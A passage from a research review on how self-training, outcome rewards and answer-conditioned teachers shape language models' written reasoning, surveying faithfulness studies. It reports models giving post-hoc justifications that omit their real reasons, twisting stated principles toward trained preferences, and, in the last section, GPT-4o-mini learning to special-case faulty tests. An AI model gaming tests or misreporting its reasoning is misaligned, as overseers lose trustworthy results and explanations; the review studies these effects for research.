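where I(r) is the average pointwise mutual information between the attempt and the correct attempts shown to the teacher. An attempt that resembles them gets a larger boost, even if another attempt is just as correct.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry. Most of the correct attempts shown to the teacher will use algebra, and these make another algebraic attempt more likely. If I(r) is log 2 higher for algebra than for geometry and β is zero, the ratio rises from 3 to 6. Repeating the process would raise it further.

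The pattern also held in an artificial task where Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through a graph. During training, some routes to the target were short and others long. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs and on larger ones. But it failed completely when some of the routes were broken, a test that required it to have learned several kinds of path.

### Replacing the solution

The teacher's prompt differs from the student's by including the answer, a worked solution in a certain style, some extra instructions, and sometimes a different thinking mode. Li and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

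They first repeated Zhao and colleagues' setup, with thinking off for the student and on for the teacher. Tested with thinking on, three Qwen3 models improved from an average of 53.5% to 56.2%. The researchers then removed the solution from the teacher's prompt and kept everything else the same. The average still rose from 53.5% to 55.4%, so about 70% of the gain did not require the solution, and the students had mostly learned from a teacher in thinking mode.

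The researchers kept the thinking modes matched and changed what the teacher saw. The table shows the change in average accuracy across five models for two limits on the length of the student's training attempts.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 points |
| An unrelated problem and its solution | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
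| Only the correct answer | −3.7 points | −5.0 points |

The bare answer did worse than an unrelated solution with both longer and shorter attempts, which suggests that the answer's content doesn't explain most of the effect. The right solution gave almost the same accuracy as an unrelated one with longer attempts, but was 1.6 points better with shorter attempts, so its content may have helped a little.

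Li and colleagues also gave the teacher wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0% before training and 39.9% after training with correct whole-number answers. With wrong answers it scored 42.2% or 40.8%, depending on how the researchers had altered them. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model got worse in every condition, and again it made little difference whether the answers were right. If the students had been learning mainly from the content of the answers, they should have done worse with wrong answers than with correct ones.

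The teacher's probabilities show a similar pattern. Before training, Li and colleagues measured how far each kind of prompt moved the teacher's probabilities from the student's. The average divergence was 0.108 with the full solution, half that (0.054) with an unrelated solution, and 0.016 with the bare answer. A finished solution therefore affects how the model writes even when it is unrelated to the problem.

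Kaur and colleagues found instead that training with the bare answer kept the model closer to the original than training with the full solution did, and shortened its responses less. They allowed training attempts of up to 4,096 tokens and used a different measure of divergence, either of which might explain the disagreement. The choice of divergence had a large effect in Li and colleagues' experiments, where switching from the teacher-averaged version to the student-averaged one increased the loss in Qwen3-4B from 4.4 points to 30.3.

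The two groups also disagree about how training affects response length. In most of Li and colleagues' matched experiments, the trained models wrote longer responses, usually without becoming more accurate. Training with a teacher that has seen the solution therefore often shortens reasoning, but not always.

More targeted help may avoid some of these problems. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Semih Kara and Oğuzhan Ersoy in which the teacher saw a critique that repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the mistaken ones. The student scored 5.3 points higher when trained with the critique than with the reference solution. The critique changes the teacher's preferences mainly at the mistakes, while a reference solution changes them throughout the attempt, even where the student's reasoning is fine.

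The teacher's access to the answer therefore seems to affect the student's later reasoning mostly through the way the teacher writes. With a finished solution in hand, the teacher often checks less, changes direction less and uses the most familiar method. The student learns these habits and applies them to new problems, where it has no solution to rely on.

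## What outcome rewards do to reasoning without a hint

Training with outcome rewards requires no hint or teacher. Because the prompt doesn't reveal the answer, any post-hoc justification must come from the model's own inclination toward an answer.

### Equal credit for every token

An outcome reward doesn't show which step caused the success or failure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, GRPO applies the same signal to every token in a response, regardless of what each one contributed. In the earlier example with 4 correct attempts out of 16, the weight of +1.7 applies equally to the decisive calculation, a wrong turn that the model later abandoned, and a remark such as "what a fun problem".

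*OPPO* (2026), which proposes a finer-grained method, describes the ideal alternative. V is the model's chance of ending on the correct answer, given the text so far. Each token's credit is the change in V when the model writes it, and the credits add up to the final reward minus the initial V. Suppose V starts at 0.25. Converting minutes to hours raises it to 0.75, the remark leaves it there, and the last calculation raises it to 1. The credits for these three steps are 0.5, 0 and 0.25.

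VinePPO estimates V by stopping partway through an attempt, letting the model finish it several times, and averaging the scores. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that the computation required grows with the number of extra continuations.

GRPO's equal credit is less crude over many attempts than it is in any one of them. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average push on the rationale is

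Σ ∇p(r | x) · p(correct | x, r),

where the sum runs over all rationales. If every rationale gives the same chance c of a correct answer, this equals c · Σ ∇p(r | x), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The same holds for STaR without hints, which approximates a policy gradient. A useless remark appears about equally often in correct and incorrect attempts, so its gains and losses cancel. They don't cancel exactly in a batch of 16, so useless text can still drift at random.

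### How a justification earns the reward

Suppose a model has to choose between $50 today and $70 in a month, and training rewards choosing to wait. In 12 of 16 attempts, the model already writes that waiting is worthwhile and chooses the $70. In the other 4, it writes that money in hand is certain and chooses the $50. Each token in the first group gets a weight of about +0.6 and each token in the second about −1.7, so training strengthens both the choice to wait and the argument for it.

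Whether this continues depends on how strongly the model already favors waiting. If it would choose to wait whatever it had written, the argument has no effect on the reward, and training doesn't consistently make it more or less likely. But if the model tends to stick to the side it has started arguing for, writing "patience pays" makes the rewarded choice more likely. Training then reinforces the argument because it keeps the model on one side, even if the argument is bad. The trained model may then write "patience pays" about other choices, including some where waiting is a mistake.

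Like filtering by correct answers, outcome rewards favour good reasoning only if it succeeds more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO. Let s be the share of rationales that are sound, α the chance that a sound rationale ends in the correct answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and σ the standard deviation of the scores. With many attempts per question, the average weights approach

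sound: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ  
unsound: −s(α − β)/σ.

In the earlier example, derivations make up 10% of rationales and succeed 90% of the time, while assertions succeed 20% of the time. Their average weights are about +1.4 and −0.16, respectively. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases can also lead it to correct answers through flawed reasoning, and that training may then reinforce the flaws.

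### Problems that require reasoning

The gap between α and β should be widest on problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study such a problem in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The model is given a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains, along with a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. The researchers prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can reliably do this in one step for chains of every length.

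They then prove that rewarding only the final answer teaches a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain directly, link by link, even though it could also earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth until it reached the end.

The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight tendency to move forward and that some training problems start near the end of a chain. Without these easy problems, learning takes exponentially long. An untrained model that starts far from the end almost always strays and is then equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good.

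The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. Trained only on problems at difficulty level 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Trained on an equal mix of levels 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%, and it still solved 91.6% when the mix covered only levels 1 to 10. For a simpler version with a single chain of dependencies, a language model reviewed 100 of the trained model's correct solutions and judged that 98 traced the chain back to its start and then calculated forward.

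The results look very different on the many tasks that don't require written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with outcome rewards. To measure a rationale's causal importance, they cut it off at successive points, much as Datta and colleagues did, and compared the probability of the final answer at each point with its probability after the full rationale. A score near zero means the answer was settled almost from the start.

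Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out concrete calculations that affected its answers. On a task about transforming grids of numbers, it became more accurate while its rationales shrank to vague plans.

The researchers also trained a version of the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where the rationales ended up having little causal effect on the answer and being too vague for another model to recover it, the version trained to reason scored about 5 points lower on average than the version trained without reasoning. On the other tasks, it scored 18 points higher. So in the first group, training seems to have improved the answers without using the rationales.

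Outcome rewards may work better if the model starts with useful reasoning. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where causal importance was close to zero and fine-tuned the model on 64 rationales from a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. After training with outcome rewards, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the fine-tuning, and accuracy was also higher. Adding a direct reward for causal importance also raised it, without reducing accuracy.

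### Conflicting evidence on soundness

Reasoning can be causally important without being sound. Wen and colleagues compared the reasoning of the base model Qwen2.5-32B with that of a version trained on outcome rewards, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. When they counted only final answers, the base model caught up with the trained model given enough attempts, and sometimes passed it. They then had another language model check the reasoning several times, and counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the AIME24 and AIME25 contests at every number of attempts.

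The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a benchmark with many physics problems. In a separate training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise within the first few updates. But even after the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The checking model can also make mistakes, and it checks only whether the written reasoning is sound, so a post-hoc justification can pass.

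Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, intervened on what the model read before answering. In one test they replaced the rationale with randomised reasoning, and in another they added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. They measured each effect as the share of the model's accuracy lost after the change. Ideally, the answer would depend on the rationale, not the suggestion. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on maths problems and tested them on six maths and logic tasks.

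| | Average effect of replacing the rationale | Average effect of the wrong suggestion | Tasks with the ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41% | 56% | 0 |
| After 2,000 training steps | 65% | 15% | 2 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 61% | 7% | 1 |
| After 2,000 training steps | 59% | 5% | 4 |

Training made the base model's answers depend more on the rationale and much less on the suggestion. The instruction-tuned model's answers came to depend slightly less on the rationale, and its additional ideal patterns came from better resistance to suggestions. This is still an improvement, because a model that yields to a suggested answer is likely to write a justification for it. The instruction-tuned model also became less easily distracted. Adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems reduced its accuracy by 39% before training and by about 17% after.

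Han, Lee and Do (2026) report a less favourable effect in *RFEval*, a benchmark of 7,186 problems. They start the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a position it would not otherwise take, then let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model has to change its reasoning or its answer in response to the argument. Its reasoning must also agree with its answer, both with and without the inserted argument, unless it states why it changed its mind. The researchers compared differently trained versions of two models.

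| Share of responses that were faithful | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by about 14 points in one model and 10 in the other. With reinforcement learning alone, MiMo-7B scored about the same as the base model, so the drop may depend on combining the two. The scores cover only problems where the inserted argument contradicts the model's own view, but the share of such problems was similar before and after reinforcement learning in the fine-tuned models.

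A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model's own reasoning has stopped mattering. Across the 12 models in the main test, most failures were inconsistencies after the inserted argument. In a "silent correction", for example, the model follows the flawed argument and then gives the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Outcome rewards favour this over reasoning coherently to a wrong answer. A model that does well on Fu and colleagues' test by resisting a bad suggestion may therefore do badly on this one because it doesn't explain why it rejected a bad argument.

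The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Outcome rewards can make reasoning sounder and more resistant to suggestions, especially on hard maths problems. They don't ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning when the model can reach it without reasoning, or that the written reasoning shows when the model has changed its approach or answer.

### Improvement under random rewards

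Some of these gains may not come from rewarding correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

One explanation is that training amplified a useful habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code in its reasoning, although it can't run it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of responses with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under such rewards, and that code correlated with higher accuracy.

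Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but one with probability 0.9 is unrestricted because its limit, 1.08, is above 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards carry no information.

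*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes two other explanations for the gains from random rewards. The model may have seen the benchmark in its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the strength of the starting model explains more. The review leaves the question open. It also reports that the gains largely disappeared on AIME25, and that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

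The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo model on meaningless token sequences. The results differed sharply depending on whether the sequences came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern, so the prompt itself can bring out abilities that random updates then happen to reinforce.

This calls for caution about every result above, particularly those from Qwen2.5 models. An improvement after training doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything, and a comparison run with random rewards would help to show whether it did. The same comparison is useful when the rewards come from the model's own votes. Wen and colleagues' results on AIME25 are less exposed to this problem because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended. Ran-Milo and colleagues found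 the same pattern in a Llama model, and the *RFEval* comparison used neither Qwen nor Llama.

### Bending principles to fit a trained preference

Rewarding two copies of a model for opposite choices avoids much of this difficulty, because a general effect of training can't easily explain why they move in opposite directions. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in this way on two sets of questions. In 288 questions, the model recommended either a safe option with a guaranteed middling result or a risky one that might turn out better or worse. In 299 others, it chose between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later. Separate training runs rewarded each of the four preferences.

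About 80% of each set was used for training and the rest, around 60 questions per run, for testing. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning before its recommendation. A fixed rule gave 1 point for recommending the rewarded option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Training made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. After 10 rounds, the model in most runs made the rewarded choice almost every time.

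At test time, the researchers added written principles that favoured the opposite choice. As training went on, all four models followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to support the choice they had been trained to make. In one response, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff. It played down the principle of creating value, writing of the later reward, "I may not even need it in a year".

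Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each response from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check the ratings, one of the two researchers scored 50 random responses from the eighth round of a model trained to prefer the immediate payoff. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When the researchers grouped the scores into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 out of a possible 1. Gemini still made some serious errors, such as rating the response about not needing the reward in a year as fully genuine.

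The main test made motivated reasoning easier, because the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles. The researchers also tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the principles. With that prompt, the models complied more often on average, but compliance still fell over training in most settings, though less smoothly. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the results have no error bars.

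The strongest part of the design is that the researchers rewarded a preference for safety in one model and a preference for risk in another. In its justifications, each model distorted principles that favoured the opposite preference.

This shows that a trained preference influenced the justification. It doesn't show the reverse, because training reinforced each rewarded choice together with the reasoning before it, and reinforcing the choices alone could have produced the new preference.

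## Whether the written reasoning controls the answer

The last link in the training loop runs from the rationale to the answer, and it determines whether Howe and Carroll's models chose differently because of their new reasons. To test this link, researchers remove or replace the rationale, insert new content into it, or look inside the network for an answer that exists before the rationale begins. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) proposed two of the standard tests, which cut the rationale short or add a mistake to it.

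### Removing or replacing the rationale

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had no special training in long reasoning. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and either replaced the rationale with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 edit it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows how often the answer changed, as a range across the five models.

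| | Rationale removed | Rationale edited |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sentence about sports plausible? | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On anachronisms, the models rarely needed a rationale but usually followed a misleading one. The second finding matters more for the training loop, because a learned justification can drive a choice without being necessary for it. If self-training taught one of these models a false premise about when the telephone was invented, the model could give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right. Misleading rationales were less effective at changing judgements of social acceptability.

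### Why truncation overstates reliance

Removing text also disturbs the format in which the model is used to answering. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), for example, Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides when to speak and when to stay silent. It speaks at 23% of the moments when it should stay silent if it reasons first, and at 99% of them if it doesn't. Almost any damage to the rationale could therefore push it towards speaking.

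Cutting the rationale off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, even though the filler contained no argument for speaking. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from disrupting the format, so the 27.7% may overstate how much the decisions rely on the rationale. Mendi and Bent take the difference of 12.6 percentage points as the effect of the reasoning's content.

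This control gives a better estimate than truncation alone, but it measures only the effect of the rationale's first half. If the model usually decides in the second half, its reliance on the whole rationale could be greater than this estimate.

The same problem affects the measure of causal importance that Yu and colleagues used, which also relies on truncation. Disrupting the format would tend to raise the score, so their scores near zero remain good evidence of low reliance, but an increase is harder to interpret. Mendi and Bent gave their model a 30% bonus for correct decisions that changed when they truncated its reasoning. After training, the filler-controlled difference was 8.0 points, no better than before. Models trained without the bonus varied widely, with a difference of 4.6 points in one run and −7.0 in another, so a single training run is weak evidence of how a reward affects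 reliance.

### Inserting new reasoning

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a rationale can control an answer. The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that models almost always include. They then began the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the instruction itself.

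One version gave an absurd reason: "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN." The other gave a more plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Each of three models answered every request 100 times under each condition, for a total of 45,000 responses.

| Share of lists with the expected item | Nothing inserted | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
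| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The absurd passage lowered the share by 73 to 92 percentage points, and the plausible one by 56 to 93. The reasons may have contributed little to these effects, because each passage also included a decision to omit the item, and that decision alone might have been enough. In two of the three models, the absurd passage lowered the share more than the plausible one, perhaps because its wording was more forceful.

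The requests also had no single correct answer that the model might have given despite the written reasoning. In *RFEval*, whose problems had correct answers, models sometimes followed an inserted argument and then gave the right answer anyway.

The passage's location also mattered in a small case study by Hao and colleagues. The model attributed the omission to the user's request when the text was in the user's prompt, but treated it as its own decision when the same text was in the reasoning section. A justification learned through self-training would also appear in the reasoning section, so the model might treat it as its own too.

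When the researchers asked the models why they had left the item out, the models usually gave another explanation. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the absurd reason in 1% to 18% of cases and the plausible one in 14% to 71%. So a model can follow its written reasoning and still give a post-hoc justification when asked about the choice later.

### Finding the answer before the rationale

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If a simple formula can predict the final answer from the activations just before the rationale begins, the answer may already be fixed by that point.

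Cox and colleagues built such a formula, called a probe, for each model and task. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". The probe predicts the answer to a new question from how closely the question's activations align with the resulting direction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social acceptability. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing a rationale often helped most, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

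The researchers then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model wrote its response. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. The steered model sometimes supported its new answer with an invented premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. At other times it stated true premises but drew the opposite conclusion from the one they supported.

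GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It found a false premise with a valid conclusion in 47, true premises with an invalid conclusion in 40, and both faults in 108. In the group of 40, the answer changed without support from the written reasoning, so the steering must have affected it in some other way. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly without changing an earlier commitment.

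Probes can also mislead, because the answer may be predictable from the question alone. To check for this, Mendi and Bent trained a classifier on only the words of the conversation. It scored 0.63, and their probe scored 0.66 before the model began reasoning, so the probe's score gave little evidence of an early decision. That score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the rationale, then reached 0.98 at the end. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, a probe scored 0.997 from the start.

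Alternatively, a probe may detect what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined four-option multiple-choice questions at the point just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject. The probe identified that option 79% of the time but the final answer only 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. One of the study's controls failed on this test, so the result is only suggestive.

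### When the answer depends on the rationale

How much the written reasoning controls the answer seems to depend heavily on the question's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could often identify the final answer long before it appeared in the written reasoning. Stopping once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions the reduction was at most 30%, which suggests that the models needed more of their reasoning for those questions.

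*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a rationale.

Reliance on the written reasoning also varies between models, even on the same tasks. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions, mostly of kinds where reasoning usually helps little. Instruction-tuned models changed their answers in 25% of cases and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24%. Distilled models, which had trained on a stronger model's reasoning, changed theirs in 65%.

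The distilled models were much less certain at the start, so they had more to gain from reasoning. They may also have been worse at answering without reasoning because their training examples always included it. That would be a format effect like the one in *Why2Speak*.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added a misleading suggestion to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at cases where the model adopted it. In some distilled models, confidence in the suggested answer rose as the rationale progressed, even though the rationale never acknowledged the suggestion. In these cases, the rationale helped produce the answer but left out part of the reason for it.

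Other results for reasoning models are mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the rationales of 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical exam questions. When Cox and colleagues repeated their steering experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, steering had almost no more effect than a random push. They suggest that reasoning models form more of their answers while writing.

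The fourth link is therefore likely to be weaker the more confident a model is in its answer before it reasons. Self-training could weaken the link over time if learning the training answers makes the model more confident on similar questions.

### A model trained to justify a given answer

Liu and colleagues deliberately built a model that reasons post hoc, to check whether their measures could detect it. The main one, called necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer with and without the rationale:

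necessity = [log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)] / −[log p(y | x, r) + log p₀(y | x)].

Here p₀ is the probability of the answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason. The score lies between −1 and 1. It is near 0 if the rationale makes no difference and approaches 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without it.

Because the measure depends on the ratio of the two log-probabilities, it can exaggerate small effects. If removing the rationale lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 35%, necessity is about 0.82. A fall from 99.9% to 99% also scores about 0.82, although the model would almost always give the same answer either way.

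The researchers chose three tasks that a similar model could solve at least 92% of the time with a rationale but at most 18% without one. One was to count the working days between two dates. They fine-tuned two copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 examples per task, using the same verified rationales for both. One copy saw only the question, while the other also saw the correct answer in the prompt. As training went on, necessity fell in the copy that saw the answer relative to the copy that didn't.

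This shows that the measure can detect a model that doesn't need its rationale. But the second copy had the answer in its prompt during both training and testing, even when the researchers told it not to reason, so it could copy the answer. A model trained with STaR has to answer without that hint, and on tasks this hard it would probably need its rationale to answer correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on its learned justifications when the hint is removed.

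### Reliance after training on answer-conditioned rationales

No published study seems to have measured how much a model's written reasoning causally affects its answers before and after training on answer-conditioned rationales, with the hint absent from both tests. STaR outperforms training on answers alone, which suggests that writing the rationale helps, but Zelikman and colleagues write that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that rationales reflect the model's internal processing.

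The closest experiment is in *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A teacher model with 20 billion parameters wrote a rationale for each question, given the correct answer. A student model with 3 billion parameters then learned to write both the rationale and the answer from the question alone. To measure how much the student's answers depended on its rationales, the researchers randomly replaced half the tokens in the rationales and recorded how much its accuracy fell.

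A student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so its answers depended little on what it had written. Students trained on the teacher's rationales relied on rationales more if the teacher had favoured words that fitted the correct answer better than a wrong or missing one. When asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher ordinarily wrote that "the back is not a fruit". When it favoured words that fitted the correct answer, it wrote that people need their spine to support the body.

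Wang and colleagues suggest that a student learns to ignore rationales that don't clearly support their answers, because it can predict the answer more easily from the question. If so, giving the teacher the answer could strengthen the fourth link by helping it write rationales that point clearly to that answer, even if the reasoning is poor.

The researchers made students rely on their rationales even more by having the teacher justify wrong answers and training the students to give the wrong answer after reading such a rationale. This presumably also makes students easier to mislead with a bad justification. Because the experiment compared students trained in different ways, it doesn't show how reliance changed in a single student. It also doesn't show what happens in self-training, since the teacher was a separate model.

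Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, compared the same student model before and after training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's solutions to medical exam questions. The paper does not describe these solutions as justifications of supplied answers. The average probability that the student gave its eventual answer before writing any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after training, and the student settled on its answer slightly later. Its accuracy, taking the most common of 64 answers, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of reasoning steps that another model judged false also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%.

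The student thus seems to have been less committed to an answer before reasoning, even as its reasoning became less accurate. The researchers only tracked its probabilities as the rationale progressed and did not test whether different reasoning would have changed the answer.

Existing methods allow a direct test. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) compared models before and after ordinary fine-tuning by truncating their reasoning, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with filler. A similar study could train copies of one model on hinted and unhinted rationales for the same answers, then compare how much each copy relies on its reasoning when no hint is given.

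## Whether training on reasons changes later choices

Researchers can also test whether reasons affect a model's choices on new questions by training copies of the model on the same choices but different reasons. Several experiments come close to this design, but none uses rationales written to fit a known answer.

### Honest code with suspect reasoning

In 2025, three researchers tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheats. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems and the test cases for checking its code. One test case in each problem was wrong. For example, a test might expect 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only if it is special-cased, or written to return the wrong answer for those particular inputs.

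The experiment had four steps:

1. The model solved the problems under an instruction to pass the tests, even if it had to special-case its solution. Another language model judged that 28% of the solutions did so.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, discarded any that still special-cased, and inspected the remaining set by hand.
3. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions, including the reasoning that came before the code.
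4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind, with and without the instruction.

The retrained model special-cased significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples as a control, the model special-cased less often. Training on honest examples with the instruction deleted produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on solutions that all cheated. The model cheated most when the researchers trained it on cheating solutions and deleted the instruction.

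The manual inspection matters because a few missed examples of cheating could have distorted the result. *Countdown-Code*, which studies a maths task where models can tamper with the tests, reports that models learn to cheat when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contain cheating. But missed examples would not easily explain why the control model became more honest.

The reasoning in the honest examples offers a better explanation. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the rationales, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test, then wrote a correct program. In another, it said it would return the first of three numbers in certain cases to match the tests, but its program always returned the largest. The filter checked only the code, so it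 kept both. Of ten examples chosen at random, however, the researchers judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

These rationales depended on an instruction rather than a known answer, but deleting the instruction serves the same purpose as removing the hint in STaR.

### Why honest examples might teach cheating

The simplest explanation is that training made the suspect reasoning more common, and that this reasoning sometimes leads to cheating. Suppose that before training, the model states an intention to pass the tests in 8% of its attempts and special-cases the tests in half of those, so it cheats 4% of the time. If training raises the share of such rationales to 32%, as in the training examples, and half still lead to cheating, the model cheats 16% of the time.

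The honest code has the opposite effect, because each example also teaches the model to write an honest program after this reasoning. In this illustration, cheating would become rarer overall only if the chance of cheating after such a rationale fell from 50% to below 12.5%. Training on perfect outcomes can therefore increase cheating if it changes the model's reasoning more than it changes what the model does after that reasoning.

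Both models were trained on the same kind of reasoning, so that reasoning alone can't explain the difference. The instruction probably matters because it makes talk of passing tests unsurprising, so training on that talk changes the weights less. The control model can also learn to associate such talk with the instruction, whereas the other model has to learn it as part of how it normally programs.

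A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text through statistical patterns with no visible connection to it. This seems to work best when the two models start from the same weights, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. In every one, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where subliminal learning may have contributed.

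Some readers of the study found the result unsurprising because deleting an instruction from the examples teaches a model to behave as if the instruction were still there, and this instruction encouraged cheating. The researchers largely agreed, but were surprised that the effect could outweigh training examples that were all honest. One of them, Alex Turner, thinks the result supports the view that rewards strengthen whatever computations came before them, including bad reasons for good actions.

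One reader suggested a more direct experiment that would keep only honest solutions whose reasoning never mentions the tests. This would vary the reasons while holding code quality fixed. Before the experiment was run, a member of the team guessed that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The original experiment also didn't establish whether the retrained model's written reasoning caused its new cheating.

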